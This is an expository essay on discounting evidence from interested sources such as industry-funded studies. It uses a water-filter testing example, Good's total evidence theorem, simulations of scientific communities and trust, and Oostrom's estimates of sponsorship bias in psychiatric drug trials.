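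The model is less informative about how quickly discounts should shrink. It covers a single study with a yes-or-no result, and *Conflict of Interest and the Principle of Total Evidence* leaves larger bodies of research to later work. This limit matters because several studies paid for by one company may share the same distortion, so a second favourable study adds less than the first.

### Honest researchers, chosen by the funder

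A reader who can inspect every protocol and every reading still has to decide which methods are good, and funders can influence that decision too. Holman and Bruner describe how this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s some cardiologists, including Bernard Lown at Harvard, wanted to test whether the drugs prevented deaths. Others, including Joel Morganroth, measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular beats, which took days or weeks instead of years. Companies funded the researchers who used the quicker measure. Those researchers published prolifically, wrote textbooks and advised regulators, and their measure gradually became standard.

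In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs increased deaths. Estimates of how many people they had killed run to tens or hundreds of thousands. Yet Morganroth had held the same views before companies supported him, and anyone reading the papers could see that the studies measured heartbeats instead of survival.

Holman and Bruner reproduced the effect in a version of the two-option model that Weatherall and colleagues used for tobacco. Their 20 researchers update rationally and share everything, but use different methods, some of which make the worse treatment look better. Newcomers copy the methods of established researchers, and are more likely to copy the most productive ones. A company pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods already favor its drug. This funding made the community less likely to settle on the better treatment, and the problem worsened as the company spent more.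 The money had no such effect when all the researchers used equally good methods, because the company then had no favorable methods to select.

Independent funding can make matters worse if it goes to the most productive researchers, because some of them are productive thanks to the company. Holman and Bruner instead propose a public funder that ignores company-funded work when assessing applicants.

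Knowing who funded a trial can help a reader even when she can inspect its methods. If she does not know whether suppressing irregular heartbeats saves lives, she can ask why companies prefer to measure that suppression. She no longer needs to ask once she has a trial that counts deaths.

### Accurate answers to a convenient question

Interested sources can also mislead by choosing which questions to fund. Coca-Cola paid for research on exercise and body weight, partly through a group called the Global Energy Balance Network. Lack of exercise does contribute to obesity, and the studies could be sound, but they drew attention away from sugary drinks. Philosophers of science call this industrial distraction.

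It can work even on a reader who weighs each study correctly. Suppose she thinks that the major cause of rising obesity is equally likely to be sugary drinks alone, inactivity alone, or both. Drinks are a cause in two of these three cases, so she gives them a probability of 0.67. A sound study then shows that inactivity is a major cause. This rules out "drinks alone", so her probability for drinks falls to 0.5.

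If both are in fact major causes, the study has made her more accurate about exercise but less accurate about drinks. Discounting it would make her less accurate about exercise and could at best return her to 0.67 on drinks, whereas a good study of drinks would have taken her close to 1. The company's choice to fund exercise research may hint that it feared what a study of drinks would find, but only if a company with harmless drinks would have been less likely to make that choice.

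The reader needs the study that the company did not fund, and sometimes a rival pays for it. In the mid-twentieth century, the sugar industry funded research linking dietary fat to heart disease, while egg and dairy groups funded research linking heart disease to sugar. If there is no rival, a public body could collect money from industry and decide for itself which questions and laboratories to support.

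## What is lost by ignoring interested sources altogether?

A reader could avoid the work of figuring out how a funder influenced a study by ignoring everything that interested sources report. This would keep them from misleading her, but she would also lose whatever she could have learned from them. Decision theory offers a way to measure that loss.

### Why free evidence should not hurt

The principle of total evidence comes from Carnap's *On the application of inductive logic* (1947). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he regarded it as a rule of method, not as part of inductive logic. That left open why anyone should follow it.

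In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why we should use all the evidence we have. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, retells his example of a bet on a racehorse called Eclipse. A bettor can work out the probability that Eclipse wins from the fact that the champion jockey is riding him, or from that fact and everything else she knows. If probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, both answers are correct. Everyone would rather bet on the second, but this view of probability doesn't explain why.

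In a 1967 note, I. J. Good compared choosing an action now with making a free observation first and then choosing. He proved that observing first never lowers expected utility (the average payoff weighted by probability), and that it raises it unless one action would be best whatever the observation showed. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, Leonard Savage published one in 1954, and Torsell finds a close forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

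The water filter shows how the proof works. Suppose that adopting the filter pays +1 if it works and −1 if it doesn't, that declining pays 0, and that the buyer's prior is 0.3. With no further evidence, adopting is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so she declines. Now a disinterested laboratory offers to test the filter. As before, it passes 80% of working filters and 20% of useless ones. The −0.4 splits into two parts, one for each result:

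- Adopting when the filter passes: 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.2 = +0.10
- Adopting when the filter fails: 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.50

A buyer who chooses before the test must accept both the +0.10 and the −0.50, or neither. If she sees the result first, she can take the +0.10 and avoid the −0.50, so the test is worth 0.10 to her. Good's proof extends this to any number of actions and results, because picking the best action for each result can't do worse on average than picking one action for all of them.

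Good's note also covers evidence that a person already has, because she can think of it as a record and consulting the record is another free observation. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the theorem to observations that leave the observer unsure what she saw.

### The buyer and the interested company

If the company runs up to two tests and announces the first pass, it will announce a pass for 96% of working filters and 36% of useless ones. A buyer who adopts the filter after every announcement has an expected payoff of 0.3 × 0.96 − 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.036. If the company runs up to five tests, it will announce a pass for nearly all working filters and 67% of useless ones, and the buyer's expected payoff falls to −0.17.

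| Buyer (prior 0.3) | Disinterested study | Up to two tests | Up to five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts correctly | 0.10 | 0.036 | 0 |
| Ignores the source | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes a pass at face value | 0.10 | 0.036 | −0.17 |
| Always assumes two tests | 0.10 | 0.036 | −0.17 |
| Always assumes five tests | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The buyer should adopt a filter only if her probability that it works is above 0.5. After a pass, the correct probability is 0.63 for the laboratory, 0.53 for the two-test company and 0.39 for the five-test company. A buyer who takes passes at face value assigns 0.63 in all three cases. She is overconfident about the two-test company's filters but still makes the right choice.

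How much a buyer loses by ignoring a source also depends on what she would have done without it. If her prior is 0.6, she adopts with no evidence and expects 0.2. The five-test company's silence is now useful to her, since it stays silent about a third of useless filters and almost no working ones. If she adopts after a pass and declines after silence, she expects 0.33. With the two-test company she expects 0.43, compared with 0.40 from the disinterested laboratory, because a filter that fails one of the company's tests can still pass the other. She would therefore lose more by ignoring the two-test company than by ignoring the laboratory, provided she knows that the company tested its filter.

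The fourth row of the table shows the main danger, which is underestimating how many tests the company ran. Good's theorem is about expected utility calculated with the reader's own probabilities. A buyer who believes the company ran up to two tests expects to gain 0.036 by listening. If the company in fact ran up to five, she loses 0.17 on average, as much as a buyer who made no allowance for selection. The opposite mistake does less harm here, because a buyer who assumes five tests when there were two only misses a gain of 0.036.

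A buyer who isn't sure of the maximum number of tests the company would run can average over the possibilities. If she is certain that the maximum was either two or five, she should adopt after a pass only if she thinks the probability that it was five is below about 17%.

### When ignoring a source is reasonable

*The principle of total evidence reprised*, by Taroni, Aitken and colleagues, applies the theorem to criminal trials. It quotes the statistician Dennis Lindley, who concluded in 1985 that courts should exclude evidence only because of its cost. This conflicted with English law, which did not let courts use a defendant's bad character to raise the probability of guilt. Lindley acknowledged that he might have forgotten "some material fact" in applying the theory to legal practice.

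In a trial, each side chooses what to show the jury. If a juror hears something only because a lawyer expected it to mislead her, updating on it will probably make her beliefs less accurate, unless she can correctly allow for the lawyer's motive. Investors have the same problem. Before Enron collapsed in 2001, its admirers pointed out that *Fortune* had repeatedly named it the most innovative company in America. This was true, but it drew attention away from the risks Enron was taking, and few people asked whether the magazine's past choices had been good investments.

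A reader who has to guess the selection rule will tend to make errors that favour the source. If a company knows that buyers assume two tests, it can gain by running five, since it will then announce passes for 67% of its useless filters instead of 36%. If she can't put an upper limit on how many tests the company ran, ignoring its announcements and getting 0 may be the best she can do.

Courts and investors rarely dismiss everything an interested party says. They give more weight to evidence that is hard to manipulate, or whose author would suffer if it proved false. Investors can sue over a misleading press release, and accounting rules limit how a company can present its profits. These safeguards can fail, as they did when Enron's executives falsified its accounts, but they give readers some basis for judging how far to trust a report.

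A buyer also loses nothing by ignoring a report if no plausible reading of it would change her decision. If her prior is 0.3, she needs a likelihood ratio above 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, before she should adopt. A pass has a ratio of 2.7 if the company ran up to two tests and 2.0 if it ran up to three. If she is confident that the company was prepared to run at least three, she can ignore the announcement without working out the exact discount. But she shouldn't dismiss several reports by judging each one separately. Three independent reports with a ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 8, which would raise her belief from 0.3 to 0.77.

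A second reason to ignore a source is that reading it takes attention, and Good's theorem covers only free evidence. McLaughlin argues in *Rationality and Total Evidence* that a rational inquirer should seek the optimal amount of evidence. The two-test company's announcement is worth 0.036 to our buyer, so she should skip it if the attention needed to read it is worth more than that to her.

She may also have to pay to find out how an interested source selected its results. Suppose she thinks that two tests and five are equally likely. Adopting after a pass would then lose her 0.067 on average, so she declines. If she could learn the number of tests, she would adopt only after a pass from a two-test company. This is worth half of 0.036, or 0.018, so she should pay no more than that for the information. A public register that costs almost nothing to consult could therefore make a source worth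 hearing when a private investigation would not.

The third reason is that refusing to listen can change what sources do. Good's proof assumes that making the observation does not affect how well each action turns out. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes several cases in which this assumption fails. In the simplest, looking up the villain of a crime novel spoils the book.

In another, someone must choose between a black box and a white one, and may first look out of the window to check for rain. The weather has nothing to do with the boxes. But a reliable predictor has already put $1 in the black box if she predicted that the person would look, or $2 in the white box if she predicted the opposite. Schwarz assumes causal decision theory, on which people judge an action only by what it would bring about. A person who thinks the two predictions equally likely then expects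 $1 if she doesn't look and $0.50 if she does. Looking is free, but she does better not to look because the predictor left more money for people who don't.

A company that adapts to its buyers can create a similar situation. Suppose it runs up to two hidden tests if buyers accept unregistered results. If they refuse such results, it either registers a single test and reports the outcome or stops testing. Accepting unregistered results is worth 0.036 to a buyer, a registered test is worth 0.10, and no test is worth 0. Refusing unregistered results is therefore better for buyers if the company is more than 36% likely to register a test.

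This threat works only if the company expects buyers to keep refusing. Once it has run its hidden tests and announced a pass, each buyer gains 0.036 by giving in. One buyer's refusal is also unlikely to affect what the company does. A regulator or a medical journal is better placed to make the threat, because it can publish a rule and apply it to everyone. The rule should accept registered results from the same companies, because otherwise the companies would have no reason to register.

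### What exclusion would leave in medicine

Industry funds so much clinical research that ignoring industry-funded studies could leave a reviewer with little evidence. *Conflict of Interest and the Principle of Total Evidence* says that large trials without a conflict of interest are often unavailable. A regulator who ignored company-sponsored trials could not judge whether most new drugs work.

Excluding sponsored trials reduces bias but increases random error, provided enough other trials remain. Suppose a reviewer has ten equally large trials, and sponsorship inflates the results of seven by the same amount. Averaging all ten keeps 70% of that inflation, while averaging only the other three removes it but leaves more random error. By the usual measure, average squared distance from the truth, the uncorrected average of all ten is more accurate if the inflation is less than about 0.7 of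 one trial's standard error. With 100 trials in the same proportions, the limit falls to about 0.2, because additional trials reduce random error but not shared inflation. Excluding sponsored trials therefore does the most harm when research is scarce.

Jeffrey Drazen, then editor-in-chief of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, defended industry-funded trials in a September 2012 editorial, "Believe the Data". He was responding to an experiment in the same issue, in which doctors were less willing to act on a trial if they read that a company had funded it. Howard Brody (2012) quotes the editorial in *NEJM: Overly Defensive, or Just Naive?*. Drazen wrote that a trial's validity should depend on its design, the quality of its data and analysis, and "the fairness of results reporting", ideally without regard to funding. He added that patients had put themselves at risk to provide the data,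 and that "we owe them the courtesy of believing the data produced from their efforts".

BioCentury's *NEJM editor* (2012) reports Drazen's point that publicly funded researchers also have strong incentives, such as promotion and recognition, to produce studies that change medical practice. This is true, but it is a reason to discount their results too, by however much those incentives distort them, and not a reason for doctors to fully believe either group.

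Drazen's appeal to the patients gives some reason to reject blanket distrust. If doctors ignore a sound trial, the people who took part accepted its risks for nothing. But this doesn't show that doctors should take the trial at face value. In the filter example, a buyer who believes every pass from the five-test company loses 0.17 on average, and in medicine later patients would bear a similar loss. Brody replied that respect for research subjects has nothing to do with whether a reader should be suspicious. He thought this respect should lead researchers to tell volunteers when a company has designed a trial for marketing.

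Brody also observed that readers usually can't check whether reporting is fair, although Drazen's own standard requires that check. He mentioned a seven-page article whose faults might take 8,500 pages of data to uncover. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on NEJM's own blog, made much the same point and said doctors were right to remain sceptical until researchers registered trials and outcomes in advance and reported results within a year.

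*A Healthy Dose of Skepticism Is Well Justified* (Worst Pills, Best Pills, 2012) accused Drazen of protecting drug companies because his journal earned advertising revenue from them. That revenue makes him an interested source too, but readers can still judge his argument because it doesn't depend on hidden data.

### When a community hides unwelcome results

A reader who ignores a source affects mainly her own choices, but a journal that refuses to publish some results also keeps them from everyone else. Coates (2024) simulates such a journal in *Does it Harm Science to Suppress Dissenting Evidence?*, using a version of the two-option model. Ten scientists choose between option A, which succeeds 50% of the time, and option B, which succeeds 51% of the time, without knowing either rate. In each round they test an option and submit some of their results to a journal.

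Coates compares two publication policies. The journal either publishes a random selection of results, or sends each result to randomly chosen reviewers and hides it if they all consider it dissent. A reviewer who prefers A to B considers a result dissent if it shows B doing better than she expects of A, or A doing worse than she expects of B.

Hiding dissent usually made the scientists less likely to agree on B, the better option. A few unlucky early results could lead most of them to prefer A, and reviewers then hid the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. The problem persisted when scientists sometimes tested the option they thought was worse. These tests always led the community to B when publication was random, but reviewers who hid dissent could hide their results too. The main exception was when scientists began with firmer opinions, so that a few bad results could not sway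 most of them.

Coates then added a biased researcher who tested only A and whose results averaged 53% success, enough to make A look better than B. The community still used B more than half the time in more runs under random publication than under hidden dissent. Under random publication, scientists whom the biased researcher persuaded to try A published accurate results of their own and eventually returned to B. Under hidden dissent, the biased results sometimes helped A win early, and the scientists never returned to B.

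Hiding dissent sometimes did as well as random publication, or better. When a community that hid dissent settled on B, it stayed there, whereas under random publication the biased researcher kept drawing people back to A for a while. Average use of B was therefore similar under the two policies. Hiding dissent did better once there were three biased researchers among ten honest ones, or four if the honest scientists explored. Both policies performed badly by then, and Coates warns that this reversal may be an artefact of the model.

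Neither policy includes a discount. The scientists take every published result at face value, and the reviewers reject results they disagree with, regardless of who produced them. The simulations therefore don't test a policy of ignoring known interested sources, but they do show the risk of treating disagreement as a sign of bias, which is tempting when a reader can't identify the interested sources directly.

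When the scientists did agree on B, hiding dissent made them agree sooner, because those who still preferred A stopped seeing results in its favour. If reviewers began hiding dissent only after enough rounds of open publication, the community found B as often as with random publication, and faster. Coates suggests that this speed could matter in an epidemic, when delay is dangerous. The result might also justify the *South African Medical Journal*'s announcement in 2003 that it would stop publishing denials that HIV causes AIDS. By then the evidence that it does was overwhelming, and the South African government had used such denials to justify limiting treatment. But the model is too simple to establish how much evidence a journal should have before it closes a debate.

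## Can readers learn from the results whom to trust?

To discount a source's reports, a reader needs an estimate of how the source behaves. The filter examples so far have included one, such as an even chance that the company reports honestly. A real reader would have trouble learning it from the reports themselves, because she would expect a run of favourable reports both from a company with good filters and from one that announces a pass whatever happens.

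### One report, two unknowns

In the earlier example, half of all companies report honestly and half announce a pass regardless. If half of the filters work, and honesty is unrelated to quality, 400 companies with one filter each fall into four groups of 100. The table shows how many in each group announce a pass.

| | Honest company | Company that always announces a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Filter works | 80 | 100 |
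| Filter is useless | 20 | 100 |

Of the 300 announced passes, 180 are for working filters and 100 come from honest companies. A reader who hears of a pass should therefore raise her belief that the filter works from 0.5 to 0.6, as before, and lower her belief that the company is honest from 0.5 to 0.33.

She has to draw both conclusions in one step. If she first cut her trust to 0.33 and then used that figure to weigh the same announcement, she would count the announcement twice and end up at 0.56 instead of 0.6.

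If the company reports further independent tests of the same filter, and all of them are passes, the additional results soon stop helping readers.

| Passes announced | Belief that the filter works | Belief that the company is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.05 |

After the second pass, each further pass makes her less confident in the filter. Even a working filter fails a fifth of honest tests, so ten passes in a row suggest that the company would never report a failure. But a single announced failure would prove that the company is honest.

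Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, give a similar example. A university president deciding on a promotion hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three articles by the candidate in that journal would impress her, and five would impress her more, but 2,000 would make her start to doubt what she had heard about the journal.

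How much trust a company loses also depends on what the reader already thought of its product. A reader who gave the filter a 0.9 chance of working lowers her trust from 0.5 to 0.43 after the company reports one pass. A reader who gave it a 0.1 chance lowers hers to 0.21, because she thinks an honest company would probably have reported a failure. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, but they now disagree about the company as well as the filter. When the company announces a pass for a new, unrelated filter, the first reader gives that announcement a likelihood ratio of 1.39 and the second gives it 1.15.

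### Judging colleagues by their results

Holman and Bruner studied this problem in a community of scientists in *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents* (2015). They extended the two-option network model by adding one researcher who tests only the worse option and whose results are always inflated. The honest scientists update on everything they receive, and because the inflated results never stop arriving, the community never settles on the truth.

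Holman and Bruner then let the scientists choose whom to trust. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall 2017) describes the procedure. Each scientist gives each of her sources a weight. When a result arrives, she tests statistically how surprising it is given her current beliefs, and if it is very surprising, she reduces the weight of the source it came from.

Suppose the worse option succeeds 50% of the time, and the biased researcher's studies of 1,000 trials average 550 successes. A scientist who expects about 500 knows that chance usually moves the total by only about 16. A result of 550 is off by 50, more than three times that amount, so she trusts the researcher less. After a few such studies, his results hardly affect her beliefs.

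This considerably improved the scientists' beliefs, but it did not protect all of them. If the biased researcher reaches a scientist early and persuades her that the option succeeds 55% of the time, his next study looks ordinary to her. An honest study with 500 successes looks suspicious, so she gives less weight to the colleague who could have corrected her. The test works for scientists whose beliefs are already roughly accurate. They can get such beliefs by running their own experiments, but most readers of company research can't.

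### Honest scientists who stop listening

O'Connor and Weatherall examined a cruder way of deciding whom to trust, in which each scientist gives less weight to evidence from people whose *beliefs* differ from hers. They do not claim that this is fully rational, but they think it is common and justifiable. For example, someone who believes strange things about crystals may also be careless with documents. In their model, however, every scientist is honest, competent and willing to share everything, so there are no unreliable sources to guard against.

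The model again has two options, with B in fact better than A. When a colleague reports a result E, the scientist assigns this probability to its being real:

P(E is real) = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E))

Here d is the distance between the two scientists' credences in B, P(E) is how probable she thought the result was before hearing of it, and m sets how quickly distrust grows with disagreement. If d is 0, she becomes certain of the reported result. Once d × m reaches 1, she ignores the report and her probability for the result stays at P(E).

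She then updates by Jeffrey's rule, which handles uncertain evidence by averaging the belief she would hold if the result were real and the belief she would hold if it were not. With the formula above, this simplifies to

new credence = old credence + (1 − d × m) × (change under Bayes' rule)

as long as d × m is at most 1. With m = 2, for instance, she makes the full change for a colleague who agrees with her exactly, half of it at a distance of 0.25, and none at 0.5 or beyond.

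O'Connor and Weatherall give an example of how the gap between two scientists' beliefs can widen even when both learn. One has a credence of 0.6 in B, tests it ten times and gets seven successes. Her sceptical colleague starts at 0.3. The table also includes a colleague who starts at 0.2, and its figures are based on m = 2 and a success rate for B of either 60% or 40%. The scientist who ran the test moves to 0.88 in both cases.

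| Sceptic starts at | At full weight she would reach | She reaches | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Both sceptics have moved towards the truth. But the second is now more than 0.5 away from her colleague, so she ignores that colleague's further reports. Since she prefers A, she doesn't test B herself either. Her view won't change unless someone closer to it produces evidence for B.

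O'Connor and Weatherall simulated groups of 2 to 20 scientists who all received one another's results. They ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings. Without distrust, every community reached a consensus, usually on B. Over all the settings, 40% of runs ended in agreement on B, 10% in agreement on A and 50% in a lasting split. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because they depend on the settings chosen. A run counted as split even if only one scientist held out against the rest.

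The findings about what makes a split more likely are more reliable. Stronger distrust produced more splits and left more scientists believing in the worse option. A large advantage for B made splits less likely, but with enough distrust nearly every community split even when B was obviously better. If m was 1 or less, no scientist ever ignored another completely, and the community always agreed in the end, although at m = 1 agreement took two or three times as long on average as without distrust. O'Connor and Weatherall tried several other formulas and found that a split could last only if scientists whose beliefs were far enough apart had no influence on each other, or a negative one.

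They also tried a version with negative influence, in which a scientist who distrusts a colleague enough moves away from what the colleague's evidence supports. Splits became slightly more common, false beliefs generally did too, and the sceptics' credence in B fell below 0.01 instead of staying moderate. Like the fourth response to the filter company, these scientists count a report against the claim it supports, but here the colleagues had done nothing to warrant distrust.

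O'Connor and Weatherall's real example is Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks. Most physicians think it does not persist after a short course of antibiotics, and randomised trials have found no benefit from long courses. A minority treat patients for "chronic Lyme" with antibiotics for much longer. The majority regard the minority as quacks, and some in the minority say the majority are influenced by insurers who do not want to pay for long treatment. O'Connor and Weatherall think nearly all these physicians want to help their patients. If so, each side's suspicion could have grown out of the disagreement. A reader who hears that a source is "biased by industry" should therefore ask whether the accuser already knew of an interest or inferred one from an unwelcome conclusion.

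Because the simulated scientists were all honest, discounting could only do harm, so the simulations cannot show how much to discount when some sources are interested. O'Connor and Weatherall make this point themselves, citing the cigarette companies' research committee, and note that the ability to ignore a source was crucial to the community's success in Holman and Bruner's model. Holman and Bruner's scientists also examine the results a colleague reports, which can reveal a distortion in those results, whereas O'Connor and Weatherall's look at her opinion, which may differ from theirs only because she started with a different one.

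O'Connor and Weatherall suggest a third test, distrusting sources whose evidence persistently differs from that of most other sources. This test doesn't depend on the scientist's own opinion. It works only if most sources are sound, and a company with enough money can change what most sources report. The researchers who measured heartbeats instead of deaths became the majority in their field partly because companies funded them.

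### When more evidence does not produce agreement

A classic result in statistics, which Leonard Savage stated in 1954, says that two Bayesians who see enough of the same informative signals will end up agreeing, however different their priors, as long as neither has ruled out the truth and both know how often each signal appears under each hypothesis. With an interested source, the last condition would require them to know the source's selection rule.

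Acemoglu and colleagues drop that assumption. The readers in their model are almost sure how the signals work, but allow a small chance that the signals are uninformative. Suppose two readers follow thousands of tests of a filter. The first expects it to pass 70% of tests if it works and 30% if it doesn't, give or take half a percentage point. The second expects 72% and 28%, with the same margin. Each also sees a 1% chance that the pass rate could be anything and is unrelated to whether the filter works.

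The pass rate settles at 70%, as the first reader expected from a working filter. This result multiplies her odds that the filter works by about 9,900, so if her prior was one third, she is now practically certain. The second reader had expected 72% or 28%. After thousands of tests she cannot attribute the difference to chance, so she concludes that the tests are uninformative and keeps her prior of two thirds. Both readers now expect the filter to pass 70% of future tests, but their probabilities that it works will stay one third apart because they disagree about whether passing is evidence of that.

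Acemoglu and colleagues prove that every standard model has this weakness. The uncertainty, however small, can take a form that makes both readers nearly certain beforehand that they will end up with very different beliefs. Each expects to learn the truth and expects the other not to.

Not every kind of uncertainty has this effect. In one family of examples, the outcome depends on how likely the readers think large surprises are. If they consider a pass rate far from the expected one extremely improbable, as under a normal distribution, a little uncertainty leaves them only slightly apart. If they think such rates are more likely than that, as under a Pareto distribution, a substantial gap can remain. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that when the standard model leads to agreement and the uncertainty is small enough, the readers' beliefs come close together and stay close for a long time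 before separating again. Since nobody reads infinitely many studies, this temporary agreement may be all that matters in practice.

But the uncertainty about an interested source is seldom small. In the filter example, no number of announced passes could have made the reader confident in the filter.

### One's own judgement as a yardstick

A reader who cannot judge a source by its reports alone might compare them with what she can work out for herself. In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) model readers who do this for political news. Each day the reader faces a new question, such as how well masks work or how much fraud there was in an election. She has a rough idea of her own and sees a source's report, but she never learns the answer.

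Gentzkow and colleagues define a source's accuracy as the correlation between its reports and the truth. Its bias is the correlation between its reports and the conservative position, so it is negative for a liberal source. They define the accuracy and bias of the reader's own reasoning in the same way. Over many days, she learns how closely the source's reports match her reasoning:

observed correlation = own accuracy × source's accuracy + own bias × source's bias

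She believes that her own reasoning is unbiased, so she ignores the second term and divides the correlation by her own accuracy. Her trust in the source, meaning her estimate of its accuracy, is then

trust = source's accuracy + (own bias × source's bias) / own accuracy

If a reader really is unbiased, her trust is correct even if her own judgement is poor, because the noise averages out over enough days. But if she is slightly biased and her judgement is poor, she divides a small bias by a small accuracy, which can produce a large error. In this illustration, the readers' own accuracy is 0.2 and their bias is 0, 0.15 or −0.15.

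| Source | True accuracy | Bias | Trust of unbiased reader | Trust of conservative reader | Trust of liberal reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Conservative | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.825 | −0.225 |

The conservative reader trusts the partisan source more than the neutral one, although the partisan source is much less accurate. She has correctly found that its reports correlate slightly more with her own reasoning (0.165) than the neutral source's reports do (0.16). The liberal reader concludes that the truth tends to be the opposite of what the partisan source reports.

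Hearing from both sides may not solve this problem. Gentzkow and colleagues find that readers who see every source can disagree as much as readers who see only one, and sometimes more. They can also become overconfident in their own judgement, because they explain its close agreement with a source they trust by concluding that their judgement must be accurate too.

Someone who judges a company by whether its results "sound right" runs the same risk. If her sense of what is plausible comes partly from the company's advertising, the company's studies will match her expectations for a reason unrelated to their accuracy. But she can't solve this by trusting nothing at the outset, including her own reasoning. Gentzkow and colleagues show that such a reader could never rule out that a given source is perfectly accurate, is worthless or reports the exact opposite of the truth.

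### What breaks the circle

The reader therefore needs some information that the source did not supply and that does not depend on whether she likes the message.

Readers can sometimes judge a company by whether its earlier results turned out to be right, without relying on their opinion of its new filter. Suppose a company announced that 20 earlier filters had passed its tests, and buyers have since found out which ones removed lead. If half of the filters it tests work, about 80% of an honest company's passes should be right, compared with about 50% for a company that always announces a pass. If 15 of the 20 filters worked, the odds that the company is honest rise by a factor of about 12. If only 10 worked, the odds fall by a factor of nearly 90.

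Such a record takes time to build, and it may not carry over to other claims. A company that expects buyers to check within a month whether its filters remove lead has more reason to be honest about lead than about a chemical whose effects take 20 years to appear. And if the company chooses which of the 20 outcomes buyers hear about, they have the original problem again.

A reader can find out sooner by comparing a company's results with those of a source she already trusts. If a disinterested laboratory repeats the tests, it will confirm about 68% of an honest company's passes, but only 50% of the passes from a company that always announces a pass. The laboratory makes as many mistakes as the honest company, so 20 comparisons would often leave the reader unsure. After 100, she could usually tell which kind of company she was dealing with. In medicine, readers can compare sponsored and independent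 trials of the same drug in this way.

The comparison is only as good as the reader's reason for trusting the laboratory. Suppose the laboratory secretly favours the industry and passes 90% of working filters and 60% of useless ones. It would confirm 75% of the passes announced by the company that always announces a pass, and a reader who believed the laboratory was disinterested would conclude that the company was honest. O'Connor and Weatherall propose asking a neutral group, such as independent researchers convened by the US National Science Foundation, to review the evidence on Lyme disease. They hope that physicians on both sides would listen to people whose views are closer to their own. The group would therefore need to be acceptable to both sides as well as impartial.

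The reader can also learn about a source's incentives before she sees its results. Suppose she reads a contract that lets the company stop its laboratory from publishing a failure, and she lowers her estimate that the company reports honestly from 0.5 to 0.1. A reported pass will then barely raise her confidence in the filter. A supporter and a critic of the filter could read the same contract and reach the same starting estimate of the company's honesty, which they could not do if each inferred it from the result.

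Two companies with the same contract have the same incentives but may behave differently. The reader has to start with the same discount for both, then revise it for each as she sees outcomes or independent tests that the company could not select.

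## How large is the bias in sponsored research, and do readers allow for it correctly?

The clearest way to measure the bias is to compare results when different funders tested the same thing. Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and alone funded 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of three trials that made the same comparison with other funding. With so few independent trials, the difference might be luck. If funding made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time.

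In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) collected hundreds of such trials to see whether the pattern holds more generally.

### The same drugs under different funders

Oostrom's main analysis covers 509 published randomised, double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. She measures how far a drug beats a particular rival or a placebo when its maker has a stake in the trial, and compares this with how far the same drug beats the same alternative when its maker has no stake. A maker has a stake if, for example, it paid for the trial, employed an author or appears in the authors' conflict-of-interest statement.

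The antidepressant paroxetine shows how the calculation works. In sponsored trials, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded, compared with 31% on placebo, a lead of 16 percentage points. In unsponsored trials, 25% responded to paroxetine and 23% to placebo, a lead of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for this pair is the difference between the two leads, or 14 points. Comparing leads removes the effect of anything that raised response equally in the paroxetine and placebo groups.

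Oostrom expresses results in standard deviations to combine drugs measured on different scales. On average, sponsorship raised a drug's lead by 0.17 standard deviations, which is 49% of the average lead of 0.35. A sponsored drug was also 10 percentage points more likely to do significantly better than the other treatments in its trial (the average was 24%) and 28 points more likely to come first (the average was 39%).

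The 49% figure is easy to misread because the average lead of 0.35 includes the placebo groups, whose lead is zero by definition. In comparisons with a placebo, the sponsorship effect was 0.27 and the average lead was 0.49. If half of the groups in that average received a placebo, the drugs themselves led by about 1 standard deviation, and sponsorship accounted for roughly a quarter of a typical drug's lead over placebo, rather than half.

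When Oostrom gave equal weight to each patient instead of each treatment group, the estimate fell to 0.10. This suggests that large trials are less affected, though the two estimates are too imprecise to be sure. Large trials would be less affected if companies mainly choose among results, since large studies usually leave them less to choose from, as in the tobacco model.

The effect rose to 0.25 when she compared only industry-funded trials. In these comparisons each company's trials favour its own drug, so the gap includes both companies' biases. A reader who has a trial from each maker can therefore cancel much of the bias by averaging them, provided the two companies distort their results to a similar degree.

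### Why simpler comparisons give different answers

Most research compares sponsored studies as a group with all others. The odds ratio of 4 discussed earlier came from a 2003 review of this kind. Cochrane's 2017 review, by Lundh and colleagues, also found that sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often. In a larger analysis, *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) combined 53 medical articles and found an odds ratio of only 1.39.

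The pooled figure combines kinds of study with very different odds ratios. The odds ratio was 1.26 for randomised trials, 2.09 for studies of whether drugs are worth their cost, and 22.4 for observational studies, in which researchers do not assign the treatments. If half of unsponsored studies of each kind were favourable, 56% of sponsored randomised trials, 68% of sponsored cost studies and 96% of sponsored observational studies would be favourable.

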